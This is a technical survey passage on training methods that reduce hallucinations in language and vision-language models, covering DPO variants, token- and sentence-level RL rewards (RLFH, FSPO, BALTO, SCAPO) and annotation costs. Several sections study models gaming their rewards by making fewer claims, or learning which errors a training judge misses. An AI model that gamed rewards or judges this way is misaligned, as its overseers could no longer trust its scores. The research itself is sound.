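$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

Pairs with higher scores have more similar responses and a greater risk of displacement. Razin and colleagues tested the score by training Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests. Plain preference training reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented this.

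That remedy is awkward for correcting hallucinations because it could discard the pairs in which only the error has changed. Displacement is also not always harmful. The lost probability may go to equally good answers. Yu and colleagues reduced hallucinations by running plain DPO on lightly edited responses.

Other remedies keep the similar pairs and change the loss. DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the preferred response becomes less probable than it is under the reference model, so the model can no longer satisfy the loss by making both responses less probable. Anchored preference optimization specifies whether each response should become more or less probable. One version raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Another lowers both, for cases where the model already writes better answers than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues found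 that adding a fine-tuning term, a remedy similar in kind to DPO-Positive, protected refusals less well than removing the similar pairs.

OPA-DPO contains an anchor of its own, adapted from an earlier method called mDPO. For each preferred response, it adds the term

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w)-\delta\big),$$

with $\delta=0$ in the experiments. The rejected response does not appear in this term, so the model can reduce it only by making the preferred response more probable. When Yang and colleagues removed the anchor from the 7B model, faulty responses on AMBER rose from 11.6% to 13.2%, coverage fell from 47.9% to 45.6%, and the share of descriptions that kept repeating a phrase or sentence without ending rose from 0.6% to 6.7%. HSA-DPO's severity weight may provide similar protection by accident, because a weight below 1 reduces the downward push that the two responses share.

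### Pairs in the model's own words

Larger corrections usually also differ in how familiar their text is to the model. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) provides a way to separate size from familiarity. Its method, ViPSy, trains on pairs of complete descriptions written by the same model.

LLaVA-1.5 first writes eight captions for a photograph, and an image generator draws a picture from each. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, acts as judge, comparing every picture with the photograph and noting the objects they share. Objects that recur are probably in the photograph, so the judge merges them into a short cue. LLaVA-1.5 then describes the photograph eight more times with the cue in its prompt, and the judge picks the descriptions that fit the photograph best and worst. Plain DPO trains LLaVA-1.5 on 7,000 such pairs without the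 cue in its prompt.

Nam and Jeong kept the cues but had other models write the descriptions. Their summary measure averages five hallucination scores from Object HalBench and AMBER, and lower is better.

| Writer of both descriptions | Average hallucination score |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model in training | 3.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.00 |

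LLaVA-1.5 learned much more from its own descriptions than from those of stronger models. This agrees with the equation for $\pi^*$, but it may also be because the rejected descriptions came from the stronger models too, so training penalized those models' mistakes instead of LLaVA-1.5's.

The comparison varies who wrote the text, not how much of it changed. Still, ViPSy's pairs can differ from the first word to the last, which shows that a large difference between two responses doesn't necessarily prevent learning. SENTINEL, an earlier method, also uses the model's own text but compares single sentences, which it checks with object detectors. In Nam and Jeong's tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 5.3% of responses were faulty on Object HalBench after SENTINEL and 4.0% after ViPSy. On AMBER, the rates were 13.6% and 9.6%. The methods differ in too many other ways to attribute the improvement to comparing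 whole responses, but these results don't suggest that a correction the model could have written must be short.

The cue also helped, since training on pairs of LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions without it reduced the average only to 7.14. ViPSy provides the cue for both descriptions, whereas the document that hurt Gu and colleagues' model was available only for the preferred responses. The cue also names things the model can look for in the image by itself. However, Nam and Jeong report no coverage score, so the trained model may make fewer errors partly because it mentions fewer objects.

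Nearly all the large reductions from these methods are on LLaVA-1.5, which hallucinates far more than newer models. When Nam and Jeong applied ViPSy to other models, the average score fell by only 14% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (from 9.48 to 8.16) and 22% for InternVL3.5-8B (from 8.66 to 6.78), compared with 85% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

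## Token and sentence rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so the wording is always familiar to the model and nobody has to write a correction. But as in FDPO, penalizing the wrong tokens doesn't indicate what should replace them. The model can learn the right date for the bridge only if it sometimes produces that date itself.

### Where the lost probability goes

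At each position, a model gives every candidate token a raw score called a logit and converts the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_v=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Suppose it samples token $a$, which then receives the advantage $A$. If training could adjust each logit separately, a step of size $\eta$ would change them by

$$\Delta z_a=\eta A\,(1-p_a),\qquad \Delta z_v=-\eta A\,p_v\quad\text{for every other token } v.$$

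When the advantage is negative, the update lowers the sampled token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability. The most probable alternative's logit therefore rises the most, as *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves.

In the FDPO example, the model gives 1932 a probability of 60%, 1933 30% and the right year, 1931, 10%. Penalizing 1932 with $A=-1$ and $\eta=1$ lowers its probability to 44%, but raises 1933 to 44% and 1931 only to 12%. A step twice as large lowers 1932 to 29% and raises 1933 to 58% and 1931 to 13%. The right year's share of the probability outside 1932 falls from 25% to 21% with the smaller step and to 18% with the larger one. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that, in general, a stronger penalty never spreads the remaining probability more evenly and usually concentrates it. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated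 Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) considers a position where a few candidates hold nearly all the probability. When one of them loses probability, most of it goes to the others, so a right answer outside this group gains almost nothing.

Training can include a bonus for keeping token probabilities spread out. But *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that such a bonus lowers the probability of correct tokens the model is confident in and can raise the probability of implausible ones.

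Repeated sampling helps more and is the main improvement over training on a fixed set of marks. Once 1933 becomes more probable, the model samples it more often and the judge penalizes it too. Suppose each wrong year has an advantage of −1 and the right year has 0. Averaged over samples from the starting probabilities, a step with $\eta=1$ changes the logits of 1932, 1933 and 1931 by −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09. The right year's logit rises even though the judge never rewards that year. If its probability had started at 0.1%, though, its logit would rise by only 0.001 per step.

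These calculations treat every logit as independent, but a real update changes parameters that all tokens share. The model can also avoid the penalty by omitting the date, which the calculations leave out. How often it does so depends largely on how much reward it receives for supported content.

### RLFH: a model that judges its own claims

Wu and colleagues (2023) built the first dense rewards of this kind from human labels. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human annotators with the model being trained. In its method, RLFH, the model answers a question, splits its answer into sentences and then into statements, and compares each statement with passages from Wikipedia. It labels the statement correct, wrong, or, if the passages don't show whether it is true, vague. Hedged statements get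 separate labels. The model also rates how much each statement contributes, from 1 (useless) to 5 (answers the question).

Each statement then receives a reward for truth, and each sentence a reward for informativeness:

$$r_{\text{truth}}=f(\text{label})\,\lvert g(\text{rating})\rvert,\qquad r_{\text{info}}=1.2\,\log\Big(1+\max\big(-0.9,\ \textstyle\sum g(\text{rating})\big)\Big).$$

The sum covers all statements in the sentence. Wen and colleagues set $f$ and $g$ by hand. For Llama 3.1 8B, $f$ is 0.2 for a correct statement, −1.8 for a vague one and −2.2 for a wrong one, while $g$ rises from −0.1 to 1.2.

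These values determine how sure the model should be before it states something. Suppose a sentence makes one statement with a rating of 4, for which $g$ is 1. It earns 0.83 for informativeness whether or not it is true. A correct statement brings the total to 1.03 and a wrong one to −1.37, so the expected reward is positive only if the statement's chance of being correct is above 57%. A second statement of the same kind in that sentence adds only 0.49 for informativeness, which raises the threshold to 71%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the penalties are milder and the threshold for a single statement is 40%. A vague label reduces Llama's reward almost as much as a wrong one, so its settings also discourage true statements that the passages don't cover.

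RLFH puts the truth reward on the last token of the statement, which in the bridge answer would be "1932". This marks where a false statement ends but doesn't identify which words make it false. PPO then passes part of the reward back to earlier tokens, using a second model that predicts the reward still to come. With the setting Wen and colleagues chose, each step back keeps 95% of the penalty if those predictions don't change. A token ten places before "1932" would receive about 60% of the penalty.

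Wen and colleagues tested whether the placement of feedback matters by giving the same feedback once per response, once per sentence or once per statement. They trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require several facts to answer, and tested on other HotpotQA questions and two unfamiliar tasks, one of which was writing biographies.

| Model and unit of reward | FactScore, average of three tasks (%) | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Biography requests answered (%) |
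|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 63.8 | 20.9 | 23.1 | 73 |
| Response | 65.1 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 65 |
| Sentence | 65.5 | 19.7 | 18.4 | 64 |
| Statement | 66.8 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 63.9 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 84 |
| Response | 64.7 | 15.9 | 9.3 | 88 |
| Sentence | 66.9 | 17.1 | 10.8 | 92 |
| Statement | 68.6 | 17.3 | 11.0 | 79 |

Statement rewards gave both models their highest average, with gains of 1.7 and 3.9 points over response rewards. With each step to finer rewards, Qwen gave fewer correct facts and refused more often. Llama lost few correct facts in biographies, and on HotpotQA it gave more correct facts (6.2 per answer instead of 4.6) and slightly fewer wrong ones. Each setting has one reported result.

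The scores come from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, not from the models that judged themselves during training. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a self-judging model may still write an error and then approve it. They compared the self-judge, which changes during training, with fixed judges. For Llama, a fixed Qwen2.5-7B judge produced nearly the same average, 67.9%, but the trained model wrote only 6.8 correct facts per biography. FactScore without a length penalty barely reflects such a loss.

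### FSPO: reversing the advantage by sentence

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, check the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer sentence by sentence. They found that reasoning models often hallucinate more than similar models not trained to reason. On HaluEval-QA, where a model must pick the factually correct answer from two options, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8%, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was an exception, beating GPT-4o on all three of their hallucination tests.

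Their method, FSPO, gives each sentence of the reasoning a score $R_j$ of 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The reward for the response is 1 or 0 for the final answer plus the average of these scores. GRPO converts the rewards in the group into one advantage $A_i$ per response, as usual, and FSPO then changes its sign where a sentence calls for it. For a token in sentence $j$, the rule amounts to

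$$\hat A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}R_j\,\lvert A_i\rvert & \text{if } R_j=1 \text{ or } R_j=-1,\\ A_i & \text{if } R_j=0.\end{cases}$$

If the faulty bridge answer has an advantage of −1.73, FSPO would leave the 20 tokens of the second sentence at −1.73 and change the 80 tokens of the four supported sentences to +1.73. This protects the supported sentences, but the size of every correction still depends on how the whole response compares with its group. An error in a response with an average reward receives almost no penalty. Under Li and Ng's rule, a checked sentence supplies no training signal when $A_i$ is zero, although they argue that it always supplies one, even if the final answer is wrong.

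FSPO training used 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 mathematical problems. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers repeat common falsehoods. Its score on MATH-500 also rose, from 35.7% to 75.5%, so much of the improvement may reflect general training in answering questions. GRPO trained on the same data, with and without the sentence scores in its reward, is a better comparison. FSPO scored higher than both versions on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, and its reasoning was more factual than plain GRPO's at a similar length. However, HaluEval-QA tests whether a model recognises a hallucination, not whether it avoids one in a long answer.

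RLFH and FSPO both need outside evidence to find errors, and *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) notes that most such methods do. BALTO also needs outside evidence, but it no longer sets the size of each penalty by comparing responses.

### BALTO: equal credit and blame within a response

Li and colleagues sampled groups of eight answers from Qwen3-8B to questions in FinLLM-Eval, a financial test with numerical evidence. On average, only 2.77% of the tokens in a response were hallucinated, but 94.7% of the groups contained at least one hallucinated response. Groups with five or more such responses accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations. Labeling each whole response as clean or faulty is of little use in these groups, because most of the responses get the same label.

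BALTO's judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, extracts the checkable claims from a response, compares them with the supplied document and quotes the shortest wrong fragment of each false claim. A program then finds these fragments in the response and labels their tokens as hallucinated. It labels tokens in supported claims as faithful and all other tokens as neutral, including the correct words inside a false claim. If the judge cannot isolate the error, the whole claim counts as hallucinated.

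Let $N^-$ be the number of hallucinated tokens in a response and $N^+$ the number of faithful ones. The advantages are

$$A_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is hallucinated,}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it is faithful and } N^->0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the bridge answer, the three date tokens each get −1. The 47 supported tokens each get 3/47, or about 0.064, and the 50 neutral ones get 0. The sum is $-3+47\times3/47=0$. The table compares this with GRPO and FSPO, again assuming the response has an advantage of −1.73.

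| Method | Wrong date (3 tokens) | Rest of the false claim (10) | Building work (7) | Supported claims elsewhere (40) | Connecting words elsewhere (40) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −173 |
| FSPO | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +104 |
| BALTO | −1 | 0 | +0.064 | +0.064 | 0 | 0 |
| BALTO, penalizing the whole claim | −1 | −1 | +0.28 | +0.28 | 0 | 0 |

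The balance is meant to prevent two problems. With penalties alone, a model can improve its score by making fewer claims. With a fixed reward of 1 for every faithful token, the bridge answer would receive +47 in rewards and −3 in penalties, and padding it with safe facts would raise its score further.

The probabilities at each position add up to one separately, so the probability that "1932" loses goes to other tokens that could appear in its place. The credit on the 47 supported tokens makes them more probable only in the positions they already occupy. So BALTO is no better than a plain penalty at finding the right date, although Li and colleagues describe its effect as moving probability from hallucinated content to faithful content. BALTO also sets every advantage to zero when $N^-$ is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from a sampled answer that has the right date, "9 May 1931",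 and no errors, and the date earns credit only in answers that contain an error elsewhere.

The ratio can also exceed 1 when a response has more hallucinated tokens than faithful ones, although Li and colleagues say that all advantages stay between −1 and 1. With 30 hallucinated tokens and 20 faithful ones, each faithful token would get an advantage of +1.5. A supported claim therefore gets the largest reward when it appears among many errors.

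Li and colleagues also prove that, under some assumptions, BALTO's updates vary less than GRPO's. For a response of $T$ tokens with a fixed number of errors, the proof requires the number of wrong tokens, $N^-$, to be less than $\sqrt{T}/2$. The bridge answer meets this condition because it has three wrong tokens and the limit is five. At the average error rate of 2.77%, however, the proof does not cover responses longer than about 325 tokens. In training on RAGTruth, BALTO's gradients had an average size of 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for response-level GRPO.

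### BALTO's results and the judge behind them

The evaluation multiplies two measures to get a combined score. The first is the share of responses without any hallucinated claim. The second, which Li and colleagues call informativeness, is the share of responses with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. Besides FinLLM-Eval and RAGTruth, the tests include ConFiQA, where the supplied text contradicts known facts and the model has to follow the text.

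| Test and model | Untrained, combined | GRPO, combined | FSPO, combined | BALTO, combined | BALTO, clean responses (%) | BALTO, informativeness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, Qwen3-8B | 68.2 | 90.0 | 92.2 | 93.8 | 97.5 | 96.2 |
| ConFiQA, Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | 81.7 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 99.0 | 96.2 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 67.9 | 62.1 | 70.0 | 98.4 | 71.1 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen3-4B | 62.2 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 94.0 | 56.7 |
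| FinLLM-Eval, Qwen3-8B | 34.6 | 46.9 | 48.7 | 53.6 | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| FinLLM-Eval, Qwen3-4B | 57.1 | 34.1 | 33.2 | 37.3 | 88.7 | 42.1 |

The GRPO column shows the version that rewards the share of correct claims. FSPO here changes signs claim by claim instead of sentence by sentence. BALTO has the best combined score of the trained models in every row, though on two of the three tests the 4B model scores lower than its untrained version. On FinLLM-Eval, it produces far more clean responses than before, but 58% of its responses contain fewer claims than the original answers.

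The comparison with the untrained model is not entirely fair, because the untrained model's informativeness is 100% by definition. A second random sample from the same model would sometimes contain fewer claims than the first. If the second sample had at least as many claims 65% of the time on FinLLM-Eval, the untrained model's combined score would be 37.1, about equal to BALTO's. On RAGTruth, the figure would have to be 86% for the untrained model to match BALTO's score. Either sample is equally likely to have more claims, so the true figure is 50% plus half the rate of ties, and the untrained 4B model would need ties in about 71% of RAGTruth cases to keep its lead. The published scores are not enough to determine whether BALTO made this model better or worse overall.

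A bigger concern is that the training judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also produces both measures. A model that has learned which errors this judge misses would score well without being more faithful. The GRPO and FSPO models were trained with the same judge, which makes the comparison between methods fairer but does not validate the absolute rates.

Li and colleagues report three checks that don't use this judge. On ConFiQA, BALTO raised a rule-based accuracy score from 70.6 to 80.2 for the 8B model, where the best rival method reached 74.4, but only from 36.8 to 38.6 for the 4B model. On the other two tests, DeepSeek-v3.2 rated BALTO's answers above those from GRPO and FSPO in 11 of 12 comparisons, but it did not compare them with answers from the untrained models. On MT-RAG, a test of conversations based on documents, overlap with the reference answers (ROUGE-L) was 28.4 after BALTO, 26.3 after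 GRPO and 23.6 before training. These results favour BALTO over the other methods, though none of the three checks counts hallucinations.

Li and colleagues also had the judge rewrite each faulty answer with as few changes as possible, then used the corrected answers for SFT and DPO. On RAGTruth, SFT raised the 8B model's share of clean responses from 40.4% to 56.2% and DPO raised it to 52.4%, compared with 98.4% for BALTO. After DPO, only 11.6% of responses had as many claims as before. The judge deleted sentences that it could not repair, which may have taught the model to write less. Likelihood displacement may also have contributed, because the preference pairs were nearly identical.

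### Human checks and label noise

Human annotators checked the judge on 90 samples, 30 from each test. The judge's extraction step missed 11.2% of all claims. Among the claims it extracted, the judge flagged 92.4% of the hallucinated ones, and 81.3% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. Within correctly flagged claims, it marked 89.8% of the wrong tokens, and 94.6% of the tokens it marked were wrong. If these failures are independent, about 77% of the penalized tokens are wrong, and the judge finds about 74% of all wrong tokens.

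Li and colleagues then varied the method for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval.

| Version | Clean responses (%) | Informativeness (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| No credit for faithful tokens | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Half the usual credit | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Twice the usual credit | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
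| Fixed credit of 0.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Fixed credit of 1 | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| 20% of hallucinated tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| 20% of faithful tokens marked hallucinated | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

Penalizing the whole claim lowered the score by 15 points. In the bridge answer, it would raise the number of penalized tokens from 3 to 13, and with it the total credit. Part of the loss may therefore come from larger updates rather than less precise penalties. The amount of credit mattered at least as much. Without credit, the model made fewer claims, as expected, but it also hallucinated more. Fixed credit kept more claims in the answers, and most of those answers contained an error. A fixed credit of 0.3 did worse than both 0 and 1, also on RAGTruth. This is hard to explain and may reflect variation between training runs.

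From the last two rows, Li and colleagues conclude that marking faithful tokens as wrong does more damage than missing hallucinated ones. But the two changes differ greatly in size. In the bridge answer, missing 20% of the wrong tokens removes 0.6 labels on average, while mislabelling 20% of the supported ones adds 9.4 false labels, making false penalties three times as common as true ones. If the bridge answer were typical, each missed label would mean a loss of about 8 points and each false label a loss of about 2, although such effects need not add up evenly.

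The second kind of noise is also much stronger than the judge's own noise. At the error rates found in the human check, the judge would put fewer than one false penalty, on average, on an answer like this. A more useful experiment would add equal numbers of missed and false labels, at rates a judge might have.

Precise labels add little time when a judge is already checking claims. Asking the judge to quote the wrong words added 3% to its running time and about 1% to the length of each training step.

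### SCAPO and the shortcut of saying less

The same tension between errors and omissions appears in image descriptions. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO to avoid naming absent objects and found that it mostly learned to name fewer objects. Their remedy, SCAPO, splits each description into parts of sentences and rewards every part separately. Let $n^{\text{hal}}$, $n^{\text{new}}$ and $n^{\text{rep}}$ be the numbers of absent objects, real objects named for the first time and real objects named again. The reward for a part is

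$$r=\begin{cases}-r_h\,\lambda(n^{\text{hal}}) & \text{if } n^{\text{hal}}>0,\\ -r_{\text{reg}} & \text{if it names no listed object,}\\ r_g\,\lambda(n^{\text{new}})+r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda(n^{\text{rep}}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the experiments, $r_h=r_g=1$, $r_{\text{reg}}=0.1$, $r_{\text{rep}}=0$ and $\lambda(n)=\min(n,1)$. A part that mentions any absent object therefore gets −1, one with at least one new real object gets +1, one that only repeats objects gets 0, and one that mentions no listed objects gets −0.1. Each token's advantage is the reward of the part it belongs to, with no comparison between responses.

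In an invented example, a model describes a picture with no dog as "A man walks past a bus, a dog runs beside him, and the mood is calm". SCAPO would give the three parts +1, −1 and −0.1. Adding a part about one more object raises the expected total reward whenever the object is more likely than not to be there. SCAPO thus encourages the model to keep describing, whereas with a penalty on the whole response, each extra object risks a penalty on everything already written.

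Long and colleagues summarise the results in a caption score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of named objects that are real and the percentage of annotated objects that the description covers. On AMBER, the untrained model scored 76.5, GRPO 69.9 and SCAPO 82.8. Two variants of GRPO scored even lower than the original, at 68.3 and 61.1. OPA-DPO, which had lowered coverage on LLaVA-1.5 as well, scored 67.8.

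The same pattern appears in open-ended descriptions. When the prompt asked for detail, the untrained model's descriptions contained 41.6 separate facts on average, and GRPO reduced this to 31.7. With SCAPO, the descriptions contained about as many facts as the untrained model's, and a higher share of them were correct than with GRPO.

Whether a model takes the shortcut of saying less depends on the reward as well as the unit of credit. When Long and colleagues gave whole responses a reward based only on hallucinated objects, the hallucination rate fell to 4% and coverage collapsed. When they rewarded whole responses for the caption score, coverage rose, but the hallucination rate also rose, to 17%. Assigning credit to smaller units doesn't prevent the shortcut by itself, as BALTO's shorter answers and Qwen's refusals after RLFH show. SCAPO avoids it by directly rewarding new objects.

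The finest unit was not the best either. A version of SCAPO that gave credit to individual objects was unstable, and both coverage and hallucinations rose. BALTO got better results with the smallest wrong fragment than with the whole claim, but it also balances credit against blame, so the two experiments don't isolate the effect of unit size.

SCAPO's gain on AMBER comes almost entirely from coverage, which rose from 64.0% to 73.2%. The share of named objects that were absent from the image barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. Since the descriptions named more objects at nearly the same error rate, the number of invented objects per description must have risen by about a tenth. The error rate did fall on COCO images with Long and colleagues' own labels, from 11.8% to 9.4%, and the number of faulty responses to the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench fell from 38 to 32.

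The model also became slightly better at answering questions about images. When it wrote a description before answering, training raised its accuracy on AMBER from 86.9% to 87.4%. The untrained model scored 83.9% without a description, so most of the total gain came from writing one.

### The DOPA labels

SCAPO requires labels for which objects are absent from a picture as well as which are present. COCO's annotations list only objects that are present, so an unlisted object may be absent or unrecorded. Long and colleagues therefore built DOPA, which covers 5,000 COCO images and marks each of 160 kinds of object as present or absent in every one. They took the vocabulary from the target model's descriptions, added 894 names and synonyms, and had another model, Qwen3.6-27B, label the images. During training, a program looks up each object, which avoids running a judge on every new description.

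With DOPA's extra labels, training could check 5.1 objects per description, compared with 2.7 with COCO's labels. When SCAPO was trained on COCO's labels instead, coverage on AMBER rose only to 66.1%, with a similar error rate.

To check the labels, Long and colleagues inspected 30 random images for each kind of object. Whenever they found an error, they refined the labelling prompt, relabelled the images and drew 30 new ones, stopping when a sample contained no errors. An error-free sample of 30 is still consistent with a true error rate as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Repeating the test also makes it easier to pass by luck, because labels with a 5% error rate have a 21% chance of passing each time.

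The check is weakest for rare objects. Of the 160 kinds, 76 appear in fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images. A random sample of 30 images would include fewer than one with such an object on average, so it mainly tests whether the labels are right when the object is absent. The labelling model could miss half of all toasters and still be right about more than 99% of the images. Training would then penalize a model for correctly naming a toaster that the labels missed.

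Objects outside the vocabulary have no label. If a part of a sentence names only such objects, it gets the small penalty for naming no objects, even when all of them are in the picture. If it names a real object in the vocabulary and an invented one outside the vocabulary, the whole part gets +1. The labels also cover only whether an object is present, so a description that gives the wrong colour, number or position for a real object earns the same reward as a correct one.

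## What finer human annotation costs and what it buys

BALTO and SCAPO get their labels from AI models, whereas people made the marks for FDPO and the corrections for RLHF-V. An annotator may do three things with a response: check it against the evidence, mark what is wrong, and write a replacement. For a response with $n$ errors, the total time is roughly

$$T=t_{\text{check}}+n\,(t_{\text{mark}}+t_{\text{write}}).$$

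Checking time hardly depends on the unit being labeled, because an annotator must check all of a response before calling it error-free. An annotator who gives only a yes/no label can, however, stop at the first error, which comes a third of the way through the bridge answer. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), faculty members and graduate students only labeled whether each response contained an error, but they still took about six minutes per case because they had to read the whole input and response carefully.

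Checking is harder without a supplied source. For *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) asked students to mark false or unverifiable statements, name the type of error and suggest a fix. Each response took about ten minutes and cost \$3.50. The *RAGTruth* annotators, by contrast, saw a document and six models' answers based on it on one page, so they could read the source once and check all six answers.

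Smaller units require more marking, because there are more marks and each needs a boundary, but they require less writing. Correcting the bridge date takes three words, and the check that exposes the wrong date usually turns up the right one. Often the annotator writes nothing, because the natural correction for a claim with no basis in the document is to delete it. In RAGTruth, such claims outnumber those that conflict with the document. Mishra and colleagues found that 48.3% of errors were a single wrong entity, such as a name or date, which a small edit can fix. Most of their other error types call for removing text.

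Writing a correction adds more work to some tasks than others, since a faulty translation may need a new sentence while a faulty caption often needs only one new word. In a user study with English-to-German translations of TED talks, described in *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) found that marking errors took significantly less effort than correcting them, and that the marks could still improve a translation model. In Fu and colleagues' caption test, ready-made marks cut the time for a correction by about 70%, so finding the errors may have taken most of the time.

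### A different unit for each kind of error

For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues collected both error marks and rankings from the same workers, so the two kinds of feedback can be compared directly. T5-large, a small language model, answered questions from supplied Wikipedia passages. Workers marked three kinds of error, and training used a different unit of text for each: parts of sentences, split at commas and semicolons, for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; sentences for wrong or unverifiable facts; and whole responses for missing information. Wu and colleagues chose these units because two workers seldom marked exactly the same words but usually agreed on whether the larger piece contained an error.

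A separate reward model learned to recognise each kind of error. During reinforcement learning with PPO, token $t$ receives the reward

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_j \mathbb{1}[t=T_j^k]\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $T_j^k$ is the last token of the $j$-th unit for error type $k$, so each reward arrives when its unit ends. For relevance and facts, $R_k$ is +1 if the reward model finds no error in the unit and −1 otherwise. The completeness reward is a score for the whole response. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term keeps the model close to the reference model.

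In the bridge answer, the faulty second sentence would receive 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for facts, both on its last token, "work". PPO passes part of this back to earlier tokens, as in RLFH. On the same assumptions, the date would receive 63% to 70% of the penalty, while the supported words about the building work would receive 74% to 100% because they are closer to the end of the sentence. Training therefore needs many sentences to identify the date as the problem.

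Both annotation tasks took about six minutes and cost \$1.65 per question. A worker either marked and corrected one answer or ranked four, which gives six pairwise comparisons, so marking and correcting took four times as long per answer. Workers also saw an answer that a person had written earlier, which probably helped them find missing information faster. Each kind of feedback took about 280 hours for roughly 2,800 training questions.

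On 200 test questions, workers preferred the model trained on fine-grained feedback 61 times (30.5%) and the one trained on rankings 49 times (24.5%), with ties in the rest. This gap could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of feedback took the same human time, but the finer labels more clearly improved accuracy and completeness. Workers found fewer factual errors in the fine-grained model's answers, and judged them more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%.

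The finer labels may have helped because they were easier to learn from. The reward model for facts classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, while the one trained on rankings picked the better answer only 57.2% of the time. But their margins over simple baselines were similar, about 10 and 7 points, because calling every sentence correct would have scored about 68% at the error rate in the training labels, while choosing between two answers at random would have scored 50%. The completeness model did better on pairs, at 70.9%.

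A separate experiment on toxic language tested where to place rewards, without new human labels. The same automatic scorer rated either the whole text or each sentence as the model wrote it. Average toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with one reward per text and 0.081 with one per sentence.

Separate rewards also let a developer trade off qualities that a ranking combines. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the average length of an answer rose from 75 to 110, and the share of sentences that the reward model classified as factual rose from 76% to 86%. The longer answers drew more on the supplied passages, which made them more faithful but less direct.

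### Marks from people, edits from the model

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had the model do the writing. Llama 3.1 8B wrote two responses to each demanding request about a document, such as a restaurant review or a research paper. Four annotators marked the spans they liked or disliked and selected their reasons from a list before choosing the better response. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per response.

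The same Llama model then revised each response in steps. Each step was supposed to revise one disliked span, from left to right, though it could change nearby words to keep the text coherent. A program compared successive versions and rejected sequences in which a step changed too much. This produced 1,303 steps from 277 responses. The steps give three kinds of pairs. First edits pair the original response, $a^0$, with the version after one step, $a^1$. Full rewrites pair $a^0$ with the final version, $a^n$, and stepwise edits pair each version with the next.

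These spans are much longer than a wrong date. The annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in 1,448 spans, an average of 79 words each, so a typical span would cover most of the bridge answer.

Four people compared the trained models' responses to 40 new prompts, making 263 pairwise judgments. CH-Wang and colleagues converted these judgments into Elo scores, in which the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. An AI judge made another 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts.

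| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judgments | Expected wins against rankings (%) | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 38 | 1355 |
| Fine-tuning on final rewrites only | – | 1377 | 38 | 1353 |
| Rankings | 277 | 1465 | 50 | 1376 |
| First edits | 277 | 1525 | 59 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | 70 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 71 | 1602 |
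| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 73 | 1629 |

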